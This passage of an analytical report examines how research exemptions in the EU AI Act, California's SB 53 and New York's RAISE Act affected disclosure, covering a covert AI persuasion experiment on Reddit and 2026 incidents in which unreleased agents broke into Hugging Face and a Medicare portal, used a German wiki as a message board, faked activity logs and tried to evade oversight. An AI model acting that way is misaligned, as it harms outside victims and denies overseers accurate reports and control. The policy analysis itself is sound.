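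A university ethics committee had assessed the study beforehand. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by that approval but said the lead researcher had received a warning. A university spokesperson said the committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force. The committee planned stricter reviews and would consult online communities before experiments on them. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

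It is hard to say whether a company doing the same thing would have faced the same reaction. A fair comparison would need a marketing firm or propagandist caught posting similar comments on a similar forum. The moderators apparently learned of the Zurich accounts only because the researchers told them. A marketing firm or propagandist would have no reason to do that, so many comparable cases may never come to light. A company that invented a sexual assault survivor to win arguments would also have provoked some of the same anger.

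The researchers defended their work by saying it could help communities protect themselves against more "malicious" uses of AI, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. They gave up much of that benefit by withholding the results, which left the forum without a finished study of how well the deception had worked. The people who had been deceived did get an apology.

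### Why firms may study harm less

If firms are criticised for research they publish but not for changes they make quietly, they have a reason to stop publishing or to stop studying the effects of those changes. Relias Media's *Special Report* records that during the Facebook row the ethicist Eric Meslin warned that attacking the company "could drive research underground and make it more secretive". Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments* says several companies stopped collaborating with academics on experiments after the outcry. "Several" is vague, and the companies may have kept testing on their own, in which case the number of experiments would not have fallen much but outsiders would have learned about fewer of them.

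Meyer and colleagues use an experiment by the education company Pearson to show what a firm can lose by not testing. Pearson randomly gave some schools a version of its software with encouraging messages, while others got a version without them. Critics condemned the experiment when the press reported it in 2018, although apparently nobody had complained about the earlier software, which had no messages. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had been afraid to experiment, it might have put the messages in every school and made the product worse.

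The incentive is stronger when a study might find harm. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people gave up Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The documents became public in November 2025 through a lawsuit by US school districts. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the plaintiffs allege Meta called off further work instead of publishing or pursuing the findings.

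Meta denies that it buried the results. According to Legal Reader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that Project Mercury was a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that the study ended because they could not. Such studies do have this problem, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so and may report feeling better if they expect to. The pilot is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the word "causal" in the filings suggests.

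Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate that six current and former employees had given sworn declarations about nearly a decade of the company's behaviour, backed by thousands of pages of documents. A Meta spokesperson said the disclosure had been "stitched together" to fit a false narrative. The two sides disagree about Meta's motives, and an accusation in a lawsuit does not settle what they were.

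Companies have an incentive not to run such studies, whichever side is right. If the company had never run Project Mercury, the plaintiffs would have had no such results to obtain. Nobody knows how often firms decide against a study for this reason, partly because such decisions leave few records.

### What publication and an ethics board each change

Publication ends the disclosure lag, but the researchers usually decide when to publish. Academic customs can also add to the delay, and Facebook's paper spent 222 days at the journal. Disclosing a hidden test after 873 days is still better than never disclosing it, but it could be worse than making an ordinary product change that users notice on the first day.

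An identifiable ethics board mostly affects what happens after disclosure. The Zurich committee's approval did not alert anyone on r/changemyview to the experiment. Once the experiment became public, the committee had to account for its decision, and the university could warn its researcher. In Facebook's case, the nearest equivalent was Cornell's board, which could answer that the experiment had never been its responsibility.

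Project Mercury was research in any ordinary sense, with scientists, a survey firm and a measured outcome. But Meta did not publish it, so it received no public scrutiny for about five years, until the school districts' lawyers obtained the documents.

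## What do AI laws exempt as research or testing?

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to report serious harm, but all three exempt some research or testing. Most of the EU exemptions end when a system reaches its users. California's law barely exempts research, but it counts only very grave events as incidents. New York's law uses much of California's wording and adds an exemption for universities.

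### The research clauses of the AI Act

The AI Act applies to a system once it is placed on the market or put into service. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or for the developer's own use in the EU. A hospital that builds a triage tool and starts relying on it has put the tool into service without selling it.

Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply at all to systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. The exemption's wording also covers their output and sets no time limit. A model that predicts protein shapes could stay exempt for twenty years if one laboratory used it only for research. But the clause mentions only putting into service, not placing on the market. Wernick and Meding conclude that it covers in-house research and direct supply to a research partner, but not general release.

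Article 2(8) exempts research and testing activities rather than AI systems themselves. The exemption covers even a company's work on a product it plans to sell, but ends once the product reaches the market or goes into service. It never covers testing in real-world conditions.

Recital 25 (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains how the two clauses apply together. A system that results from exempt research must comply with the Act once its developer supplies it. The Act also covers any other AI system that researchers use, so a commercial chatbot does not become exempt when a biologist plans experiments with it.

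A third exemption is in the definition of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model such as GPT or Gemini that can do a wide range of tasks. Article 3(63), which springlex (2024) reprints, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, so the duties for general-purpose models do not apply to them.

It is unclear how this exemption relates to the other two. Wernick and Meding think general-purpose models probably have separate exemptions. They also find Recital 97 puzzling. It deals with the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", and exempts any whose sole purpose is research, development and prototyping, but a prototype is normally also meant to become a product.

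### When testing involves the public

A developer can test a high-risk system on the public before launch if it follows Articles 60 and 61. (It can also do so inside a regulatory sandbox, which has its own rules.) The main conditions, most of them in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, are these:

- The developer sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products. The plan sets out the aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval.
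- The developer registers the test in an EU database.
- The test lasts no longer than six months. The developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first and explains why, according to Mishcon's *Article 60*.
- The people tested give informed consent beforehand. Under *Article 61*, they must learn how to ask for the reversal of a decision that the system makes about them, and they receive a dated copy of the consent form.
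- The developer reports any serious incident to the authority. It must also fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the test.

On paper, the rules for testing are stricter than those for an ordinary launch in one respect, because a test requires participants' consent, while a company that sells a finished hiring tool does not need consent from every applicant. However, if the authority does not respond within 30 days, a test may begin even if no official has read the plan. Police forces can skip consent where asking for it would make the test impossible, provided the test has no negative effect on the people involved and the police delete those people's data afterwards.

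The public also learns little from the register, because under Article 71 only the authorities and the European Commission can see the entries for real-world tests, unless the developer agrees to make them public. Officials could therefore learn of an incident within days while journalists and users heard nothing.

Under the legal definition, a real-world test does not count as placing a system on the market "provided that all the conditions" are fulfilled. A developer that breaks a condition, for example by failing to obtain consent, risks losing the exemption and may be treated as having placed the system on the market.

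Articles 60 and 61 cover only high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, policing or medical devices, and no matching procedure exists for an ordinary chatbot. Article 2(8) does not exempt real-world testing either, so a company that tests an ordinary chatbot on the public has probably placed it on the market.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), leaves the three research clauses and the consent rules in Article 61 unchanged. Its largest effect is to delay the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026, because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The Act's timetable, with the new deadlines from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), is as follows.

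| Start date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including incident reports for those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI; articles on real-world testing (60 and 61) and incident reports (73) |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
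| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The delay also postpones most of Article 6, which says which systems are high-risk. The articles on real-world testing and incident reports are formally in force, but they cover only high-risk systems, and no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. A hiring tool that causes serious harm today probably triggers no incident report under Article 73, whether or not its maker calls it research. The research exemptions therefore currently free such systems from very few obligations.

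The Omnibus also allows more testing on the public. Article 60 used to cover only sensitive uses such as hiring, and it now extends to many regulated products, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states permit road and field tests of products such as cars, aircraft and machinery. Their rules must include a testing plan, consent and incident reports. Unlike Article 60, the new article does not require tests to be registered in the EU database or decisions to be reversible. Dropping reversibility is understandable because nobody can undo a car's decision to brake, but there is no equally obvious reason to drop registration.

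Another change gives companies a reason to launch early. If a developer lawfully places one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep supplying the same model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A company that rushed out a "preview" of a hiring tool in November 2027 would want to argue that the preview counted as placing the tool on the market.

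The new bans leave some room for research. They prohibit supplying or using a system that makes the forbidden images under certain conditions, but they do not prohibit building a model that can make them. Where national law provides a defence, testers may also generate child abuse material to check that a system's safeguards work.

### A free "research preview", clause by clause

Suppose a Californian company trains a large model, builds a chatbot on it and lets anyone in the EU use the chatbot for free. The company labels the chatbot a "research preview" on its web page. It studies the conversations to improve the chatbot and plans to charge for it next year.

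Article 2(6) does not exempt the chatbot, because the company plans to sell it and research is therefore not its sole purpose. Article 2(8) does not apply either, because the company is supplying the chatbot in the course of its business, which means even a free preview is on the market. Even if the company were only testing the chatbot, it would be doing so in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not exempt. The exemption for general-purpose models ends too, because under Recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and supplies that system.

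The company must therefore tell users that they are talking to an AI, mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated, and meet the duties for general-purpose models. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, and the company must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises the chatbot, because the same company made the chatbot and the model. The same rules would apply if the page said "version 1.0".

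Now change one fact at a time.

**Only staff can use it.** While engineers test the chatbot, Article 2(8) and the exemption for unreleased models apply, and the company has few or no duties under the Act. Its position is less clear once other employees use the chatbot for their work, such as lawyers in the Dublin office drafting contracts. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that this can count as putting a system into service "for own use in the Union". It adds that the Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" among the examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market. However, Recital 97 says that purely internal use should not trigger the duties for models if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be covered, so the leading developers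 could not rely on this exception with much confidence. If all the staff were in California, the company could also argue that it was not using the chatbot in the EU.

**Only 200 invited outsiders can use it.** What the testers do probably matters more than how many there are. The exemption applies if the company hires them to attack the chatbot with prepared prompts in a controlled session, because this looks like laboratory testing. It does not apply if they ask the chatbot about their medicines at home, since they are then using it for its intended purpose in the real world. The company could still argue that it had not placed the chatbot on the market, because the Commission's general guide to product law treats handing over pre-production units for testing as part of manufacture. That argument gets weaker as the weeks pass and the testers come to depend on the chatbot.

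**A university uses it for a study.** The company gives psychologists free access so that they can measure how persuasive the chatbot is. Their purpose is purely scientific, but Article 2(6) still does not apply because the company did not build the chatbot for that. The exemption would apply if the psychologists trained their own model for the study and used it only in their laboratory. It may not apply if they put a working version of their model online for anyone to use, or if a commercial partner plans to build the result into a product.

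### Too much room for companies, or too little for researchers?

The legal scholar Liane Colonna has examined the research exemption as an opportunity for "regulatory arbitrage", or arranging activities to fall under the lightest rules. Wernick and Meding cite her concern that when universities and companies work together, it is hard to foresee when scientific research will turn into product development. They also cite the legal scholar Michèle Finck, who considers the exemption precarious in practice and finds "commercial activity" hard to define when the partners are very different organisations.

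Yew and colleagues give the most systematic account of possible abuse. "Avoision", in their sense, requires keeping to the letter of the Act, which the public preview does not do. A company that labels an open launch "research" is breaking the rules, and a regulator who noticed could act at once. A more plausible case is a firm that keeps a model in-house for years, calls all its work development, and uses what it learns in products it sells.

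They cite the EU's regulation of genetically modified crops as a precedent. When it began, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition. This is good evidence that firms redesign their work around definitions, but weaker evidence about research clauses, because the seed producers changed their technique and did not claim to be doing science.

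Wernick and Meding trace the EU AI Act's gaps in protection for researchers to how the law was developed. The Commission's impact assessment did not review the effects on academic research, and critics complained that early drafts had no research exemptions. An open-source licence would not fully protect researchers who release their models and code, because the Act covers high-risk systems whatever their licence.

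One objection is that a university that uploads a model for free is not engaged in commercial activity and so has not placed anything on the market. Wernick and Meding reply that many high-risk uses are in public services, so the Act would lose much of its purpose if "commercial" excluded public bodies. This reply is not fully convincing, because a public body that starts to use its own system puts it into service, and the definition of putting into service does not require commercial activity. The EU could therefore read "commercial" narrowly, which would protect most university uploads, and still apply the rules to a police force that uses its own system. Companies would gain little from the narrow reading, because they supply their previews in the course of business either way, though they might pay a university to release previews for them.

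The practical danger to researchers is also uncertain. Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to pursue universities first, but they expect damage from cautious legal departments that tell researchers not to publish. They put the chance that the Act will influence research above 50%, mainly because the EU's data protection law caused difficulties for medical research. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies mainly on one earlier law, and "influence" could mean anything from an extra form to an abandoned project.

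Some of their remedies would have side effects. They suggest that researchers could publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without a user interface, because the high-risk duties apply to complete systems, not models. Whoever added the interface would have to comply, but might know much less about the model's faults. They also suggest marking releases as "pre-compliant research publications". This would give a trial label some legal weight, as the Cyber Resilience Act does for unfinished software, but the label would need similar limits to stop companies from using it for years.

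The two camps mostly worry about different activities. For those who fear abuse, the main risk is Article 2(8), which covers work companies do in private, while Wernick and Meding want more protection for scientists who publish openly. The EU could therefore narrow that exemption and still give these scientists more protection. Wernick and Meding want the Act either revised or authoritatively interpreted. In its 2025 Omnibus proposal, the Commission recognised the need for guidelines on both clauses, but considered them urgent mainly for medical AI.

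*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter in a legal commentary, tries to reconcile the clauses without new legislation. It reads Article 2(8) as protecting work before a company starts using a system internally. After that, on this reading, the Act applies unless the system exists solely for scientific research. The chapter calls the matter an open question, and the courts may read the Act more narrowly. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Under the narrower reading, a company could use a model in that position throughout its business without any duty to report what went wrong.

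### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have further duties. The act has no general research exemption, so research falls outside it only if the definitions don't cover it.

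"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes making a model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer must publish a transparency report no later than when it deploys a new model, so giving the model to outside testers mainly for evaluation does not yet require a report.

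A "critical safety incident" is any of these four events:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
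- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the definition of deception has an exclusion for testing. Deception counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If engineers test whether a model will disable its monitoring, and it does, they don't have to report it. If the model does the same during an ordinary programming task, or in a test of something else, they may have to. The exclusion is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason not to look for deception. But it lets the developer decide, at least at first, what an evaluation was designed to elicit.

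None of the four definitions requires deployment, so a developer must report an incident involving an unreleased model to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's law goes further than the clearest reading of the AI Act, under which the developer of an unreleased model may have no duty to report. But the thresholds are high. An incident in which an unreleased model broke into a stranger's computer and injured nobody might not qualify, which matters for the incidents of 2026.

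SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* contrasts that phrase with the AI Act's silence on internal use. Developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through a public records request. The law can therefore help officials learn of a problem sooner without helping the public do so.

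The imaginary chatbot's public preview is a deployment. If only staff can use the chatbot, the company has not deployed it, but the duties on incidents and internal use still apply. Inviting outsiders to use it makes it a deployment unless their main role is to help develop or evaluate the model. The psychologists who measure its persuasiveness are probably evaluating it, but chemists who use it to plan experiments are not.

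New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53, with similar definitions of covered developers and incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than under SB 53. The Act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research. In a joint project, this exemption protects the university but not the company that built the model. For now the exemption can matter to very few universities, if any, because training a model large enough for the Act to cover costs far more than a university can normally spend.

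The table compares the exemptions. Other laws, such as those on data protection or medical devices, may still require a report where the AI laws do not.

| Law | Exempt activity | What ends the exemption | Reporting duty that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(6) | Using a system or model built solely for scientific research | Any other purpose; probably also general release | None under the Act |
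| AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before supply or use | Placing on the market, putting into service, or testing in real-world conditions | None under the Act |
| AI Act, Article 3(63) | Research, development and prototyping with an unreleased general-purpose model | Placing the model on the market, perhaps including some internal use | None on the clearest reading |
| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Real-world tests of high-risk systems, which do not count as a launch | Breaking a condition, or reaching the limit of six months (twelve with an extension) | Serious incidents, to the national authority |
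| SB 53, "deploy" | Giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it | Another primary purpose | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; summaries of internal-use risk from large developers |
| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it | Deception in any other setting | The other three kinds of incident, even during an evaluation |
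| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Academic research by accredited colleges and universities | Work that is not academic research | None for the university; critical safety incidents within 72 hours for a company that the Act covers |

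## Did research status delay disclosure of the 2026 incidents with unreleased models?

In 2026, AI models that companies were still training or testing acted without permission on outsiders' computer systems. The public learned of most of these incidents weeks or months after they began, often because journalists or independent researchers had found them. The research setting probably made the incidents harder to notice, but there is little evidence that a legal research exemption delayed disclosure. Most of the incidents fell below the laws' harm thresholds anyway, and companies in much the same legal position made very different choices about disclosure.

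### Who knew, and when

OpenAI's models caused the first three cases in the table. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

| Case | First harm | Developer knew | Outsiders knew | Dated response | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 or 9 July | 16 to 21 July. Detection lag: 7 to 13 days | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role). Disclosure lag: at most 5 days | 10 August: hearing in California. Response lag: 25 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
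| German wiki | May | No public date, but weeks before 4 September. Detection lag: unknown | Late August (researchers), 4 September (public). Disclosure lag: probably weeks | 16 September: OpenAI publishes reporting rules. Response lag: 12 days from the public report | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August. Detection lag: at most 54 days | 10 September (Services Australia), 24 September (public). Disclosure lag: at least 29 days | 14 September: the agency is strengthening its security. Response lag: 4 days | OpenAI told the agency; the prime minister told the public |
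| Anthropic's three cases | April (earliest) | 24 July. Detection lag: 85 to 114 days | 27 July (victims), 30 July (public). Disclosure lag: 3 days | 23 July: Anthropic stops its hacking tests. No response lag | Anthropic |
| Meta's case | No public date | No public date | 5 August | 7 August: a senator demands answers. Response lag: 2 days | The Information, then Meta |
| Google's three cases | May | July. Detection lag: 1 to 3 months | 18 September. Disclosure lag: 7 to 11 weeks | No public date | Google, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |

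**Hugging Face.** The company found and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. By the time OpenAI noticed, the FBI already knew, as iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports. (The start date is uncertain because Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, gives it as "Thursday 8th", but that Thursday was the 9th.)

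OpenAI had earlier warnings, which are not in the table because they came before the harm. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, 11 or 12 days before the break-in, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. About a month before the alert, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

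OpenAI agents became active on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, in May, and a moderator was deleting their pages by June. Two outside researchers discovered the activity in late August while searching the web for rogue agents. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) cites two people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September but did not say when it had learned of it, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message board* (Nolan, 2026).

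The researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent links to OpenAI viewed the site. They infer that staff had found the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI probably knew by about July, since the activity lasted roughly two months. Employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, told Reuters that the company had not contacted him.

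**Medicare.** *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the dates from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days to send the email, and the government took another 14 to announce the breach, at least 43 days in all. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

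On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face breach. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks before the notice, and OpenAI did not tell the government until seven weeks after it.

Information Age describes the Medicare agent as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* calls it a "research model". OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it happened during either evaluation or training. The agent's task was to research medical spending, so the run was not a hacking test.

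Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it checked 141,006 test runs, found three incidents in two days and told the victims three days later. The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have gone undetected for much longer.

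Meta confirmed its case on the day the technology news site The Information reported it, as The News notes. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter asking Meta when it had detected the breach and when it had notified the victim, the two dates needed to calculate its disclosure lags.

### What the law required

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, an official there, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

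KQED attributes the gap partly to the harm threshold and partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But that exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. The other kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none has been reported. A finished product that had done the same thing would therefore also have fallen below the threshold.

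In California, research status could have mattered only for the deception category. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI might have argued that the test was designed to elicit such behaviour. But it could also have argued that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it could have made the same argument about a model on sale.

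Research status could matter more in the EU. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before release and the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on the market. OpenAI had never released the internal model mainly responsible for the breach.

This argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which OpenAI distinguished from its "pre-release model". If Sol was already on the market, Article 2(8) would not obviously cover further tests of it. OpenAI could still say that Sol played a minor part.

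OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which obligation it was filed under, or whether the agents ran on a released model, so the filing does not prove that the law required it. OpenAI may have filed as a precaution, since the Commission gained the power in August to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

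The wiki incident would be hard to classify even if it had involved a released model. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives developers 5 days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. The moderator spent hours cleaning up, but nobody has shown that the agents stole anything.

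Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, so an exemption from one could not have delayed the Medicare report. The government plans to introduce such a law in 2027.

### Exemption, threshold, detection or choice?

A research exemption can delay disclosure only if someone would otherwise have had to disclose. In California, the harm threshold was enough to excuse the Hugging Face breach from disclosure. In the EU, an exemption may have removed a duty to report it, but OpenAI went public within days of connecting the attack to its tests. OpenAI's two long delays, over the wiki and Medicare incidents, are harder to link to an exemption. It reported the wiki incident to the EU anyway, and the Medicare portal's owner was in a country without an AI law.

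Research status alone cannot account for the difference in how quickly Anthropic and Google disclosed their cases, since both involved models under test. The companies' choices explain more. Some of the circumstances were similar, because the testing company Irregular was involved in cases at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic told its victims in three days and the public in six. Google knew of its cases in July but said nothing publicly until a newspaper asked in September.

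The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed even faster. Agents in its hacking tests targeted real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, apparently without success, and the institute had published a report by 5 August. It sells no models, so it had less to lose from disclosure than a company. Anthropic also had an advantage in disclosing after OpenAI, because it could contrast its conduct with OpenAI's.

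The companies' stated reasons for silence also suggest that legal exemptions were not the cause, since neither company cited the research status of the work. Google said its cases did not warrant disclosure because its model had caused no harm and had stopped once it recognised a real company's systems. OpenAI said the wiki episode resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. A private memo might show otherwise, but none has become public.

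When OpenAI launched its Astra model in early September, it acknowledged that the model sometimes tried to evade human oversight, as The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* observes. OpenAI did not mention the wiki, a specific example of agents doing this, although officials already knew about it.

Failed detection accounts for most of the delay in Anthropic's cases and possibly more than half of it in the Medicare case. The research setting probably contributed to that failure, even if the legal exemption did not. OpenAI and Anthropic ran hacking tests without some of the safeguards on their public models, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found. Internal tests also have no customers who might complain, and a few runs are easy to miss among billions.

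An alert about hacking can also look normal during a hacking test. This might explain why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, but the public accounts do not give their reason. Seetharaman and Satter write that people have often played down misconduct by agents as a by-product of cybersecurity testing. Even the Australian Signals Directorate's notice described the Hugging Face breach as "testing conducted by OpenAI" that had demonstrated advanced techniques. The word "testing" is accurate, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

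Outsiders found more cases by looking for them. In September, three of the researchers who had found the wiki activity reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found unauthorised activity by OpenAI agents. Such activity is easier to discover on public websites with good records, so an intrusion into a private company's network could have gone unnoticed.

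### What if the models had been on sale?

If every model had been on the EU market and the Commission had treated each incident as a cybersecurity breach, the developer would have had five days under the code of practice to report each incident after learning of it.

| Case | Latest date for a report to the EU | When outsiders actually knew | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 21 to 26 July | 21 July (OpenAI's role) | None |
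| German wiki | Unknown | 4 September (public) | Perhaps weeks |
| Medicare portal | 17 August | 10 September (Services Australia) | At least 24 days |
| Anthropic's cases | 29 July | 27 July (victims) | None |
| Meta's case | Unknown | 5 August (public) | Unknown |
| Google's cases | 5 August | 18 September (public) | At least 44 days |

These estimates are generous. The reports would go to the AI Office in Brussels, which need not publish them, so Services Australia might not have heard any sooner. The Commission might also decide that some of the incidents were not serious enough, or that a breach in Australia did not concern it. Nor would the deadline have sped up detection, because it runs only from when the developer learns of an incident.

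Under SB 53, putting the models on sale would have changed almost nothing, because the harm thresholds are the same before and after release.

Meta's case offers a limited real-world comparison, because Meta has not said whether the test took place before or after the model's release. Muse Spark 1.1, the model reportedly responsible, was released in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). It was therefore already a product when Meta confirmed the breach, but Meta still did so only after a press report.

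### Voluntary reporting and official inquiries

On 16 September OpenAI published its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within 6 business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Staff who think a case should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

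The targets exclude many of the cases that matter most to outsiders, because complex incidents involving third parties will generally go on a slower track. Security or legal obligations can delay the details further. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, but the Medicare breach would probably have been on the slower track. Publishing a weakness before the victim has repaired it may help attackers, which can justify delaying the public announcement but doesn't justify delaying the message to the victim.

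OpenAI published six incidents with the framework. They did not include the Medicare breach, although the company had emailed the agency six days earlier. The oldest of the six dated from October 2025, but OpenAI said it had observed all of them in the previous six months. If both dates are right, the company took at least four months to notice the oldest one.

On 21 August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models in training and evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's proposed definition of such incidents, which covers conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. SB 53's incident rules already cover unreleased models, so the larger changes would be the duty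 to monitor and the lower harm threshold.

The Hugging Face breach would meet this definition. The Medicare breach might, because the agent read non-public files. The wiki probably would not, because anyone could edit it. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach at least nine days before it made the proposal, and took almost three more weeks to tell Services Australia.

The legal changes so far do not close the gap. By November, SB 53 had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure. New York's law defines incidents much as California's does, so a breach like Hugging Face's could fall below its threshold too.

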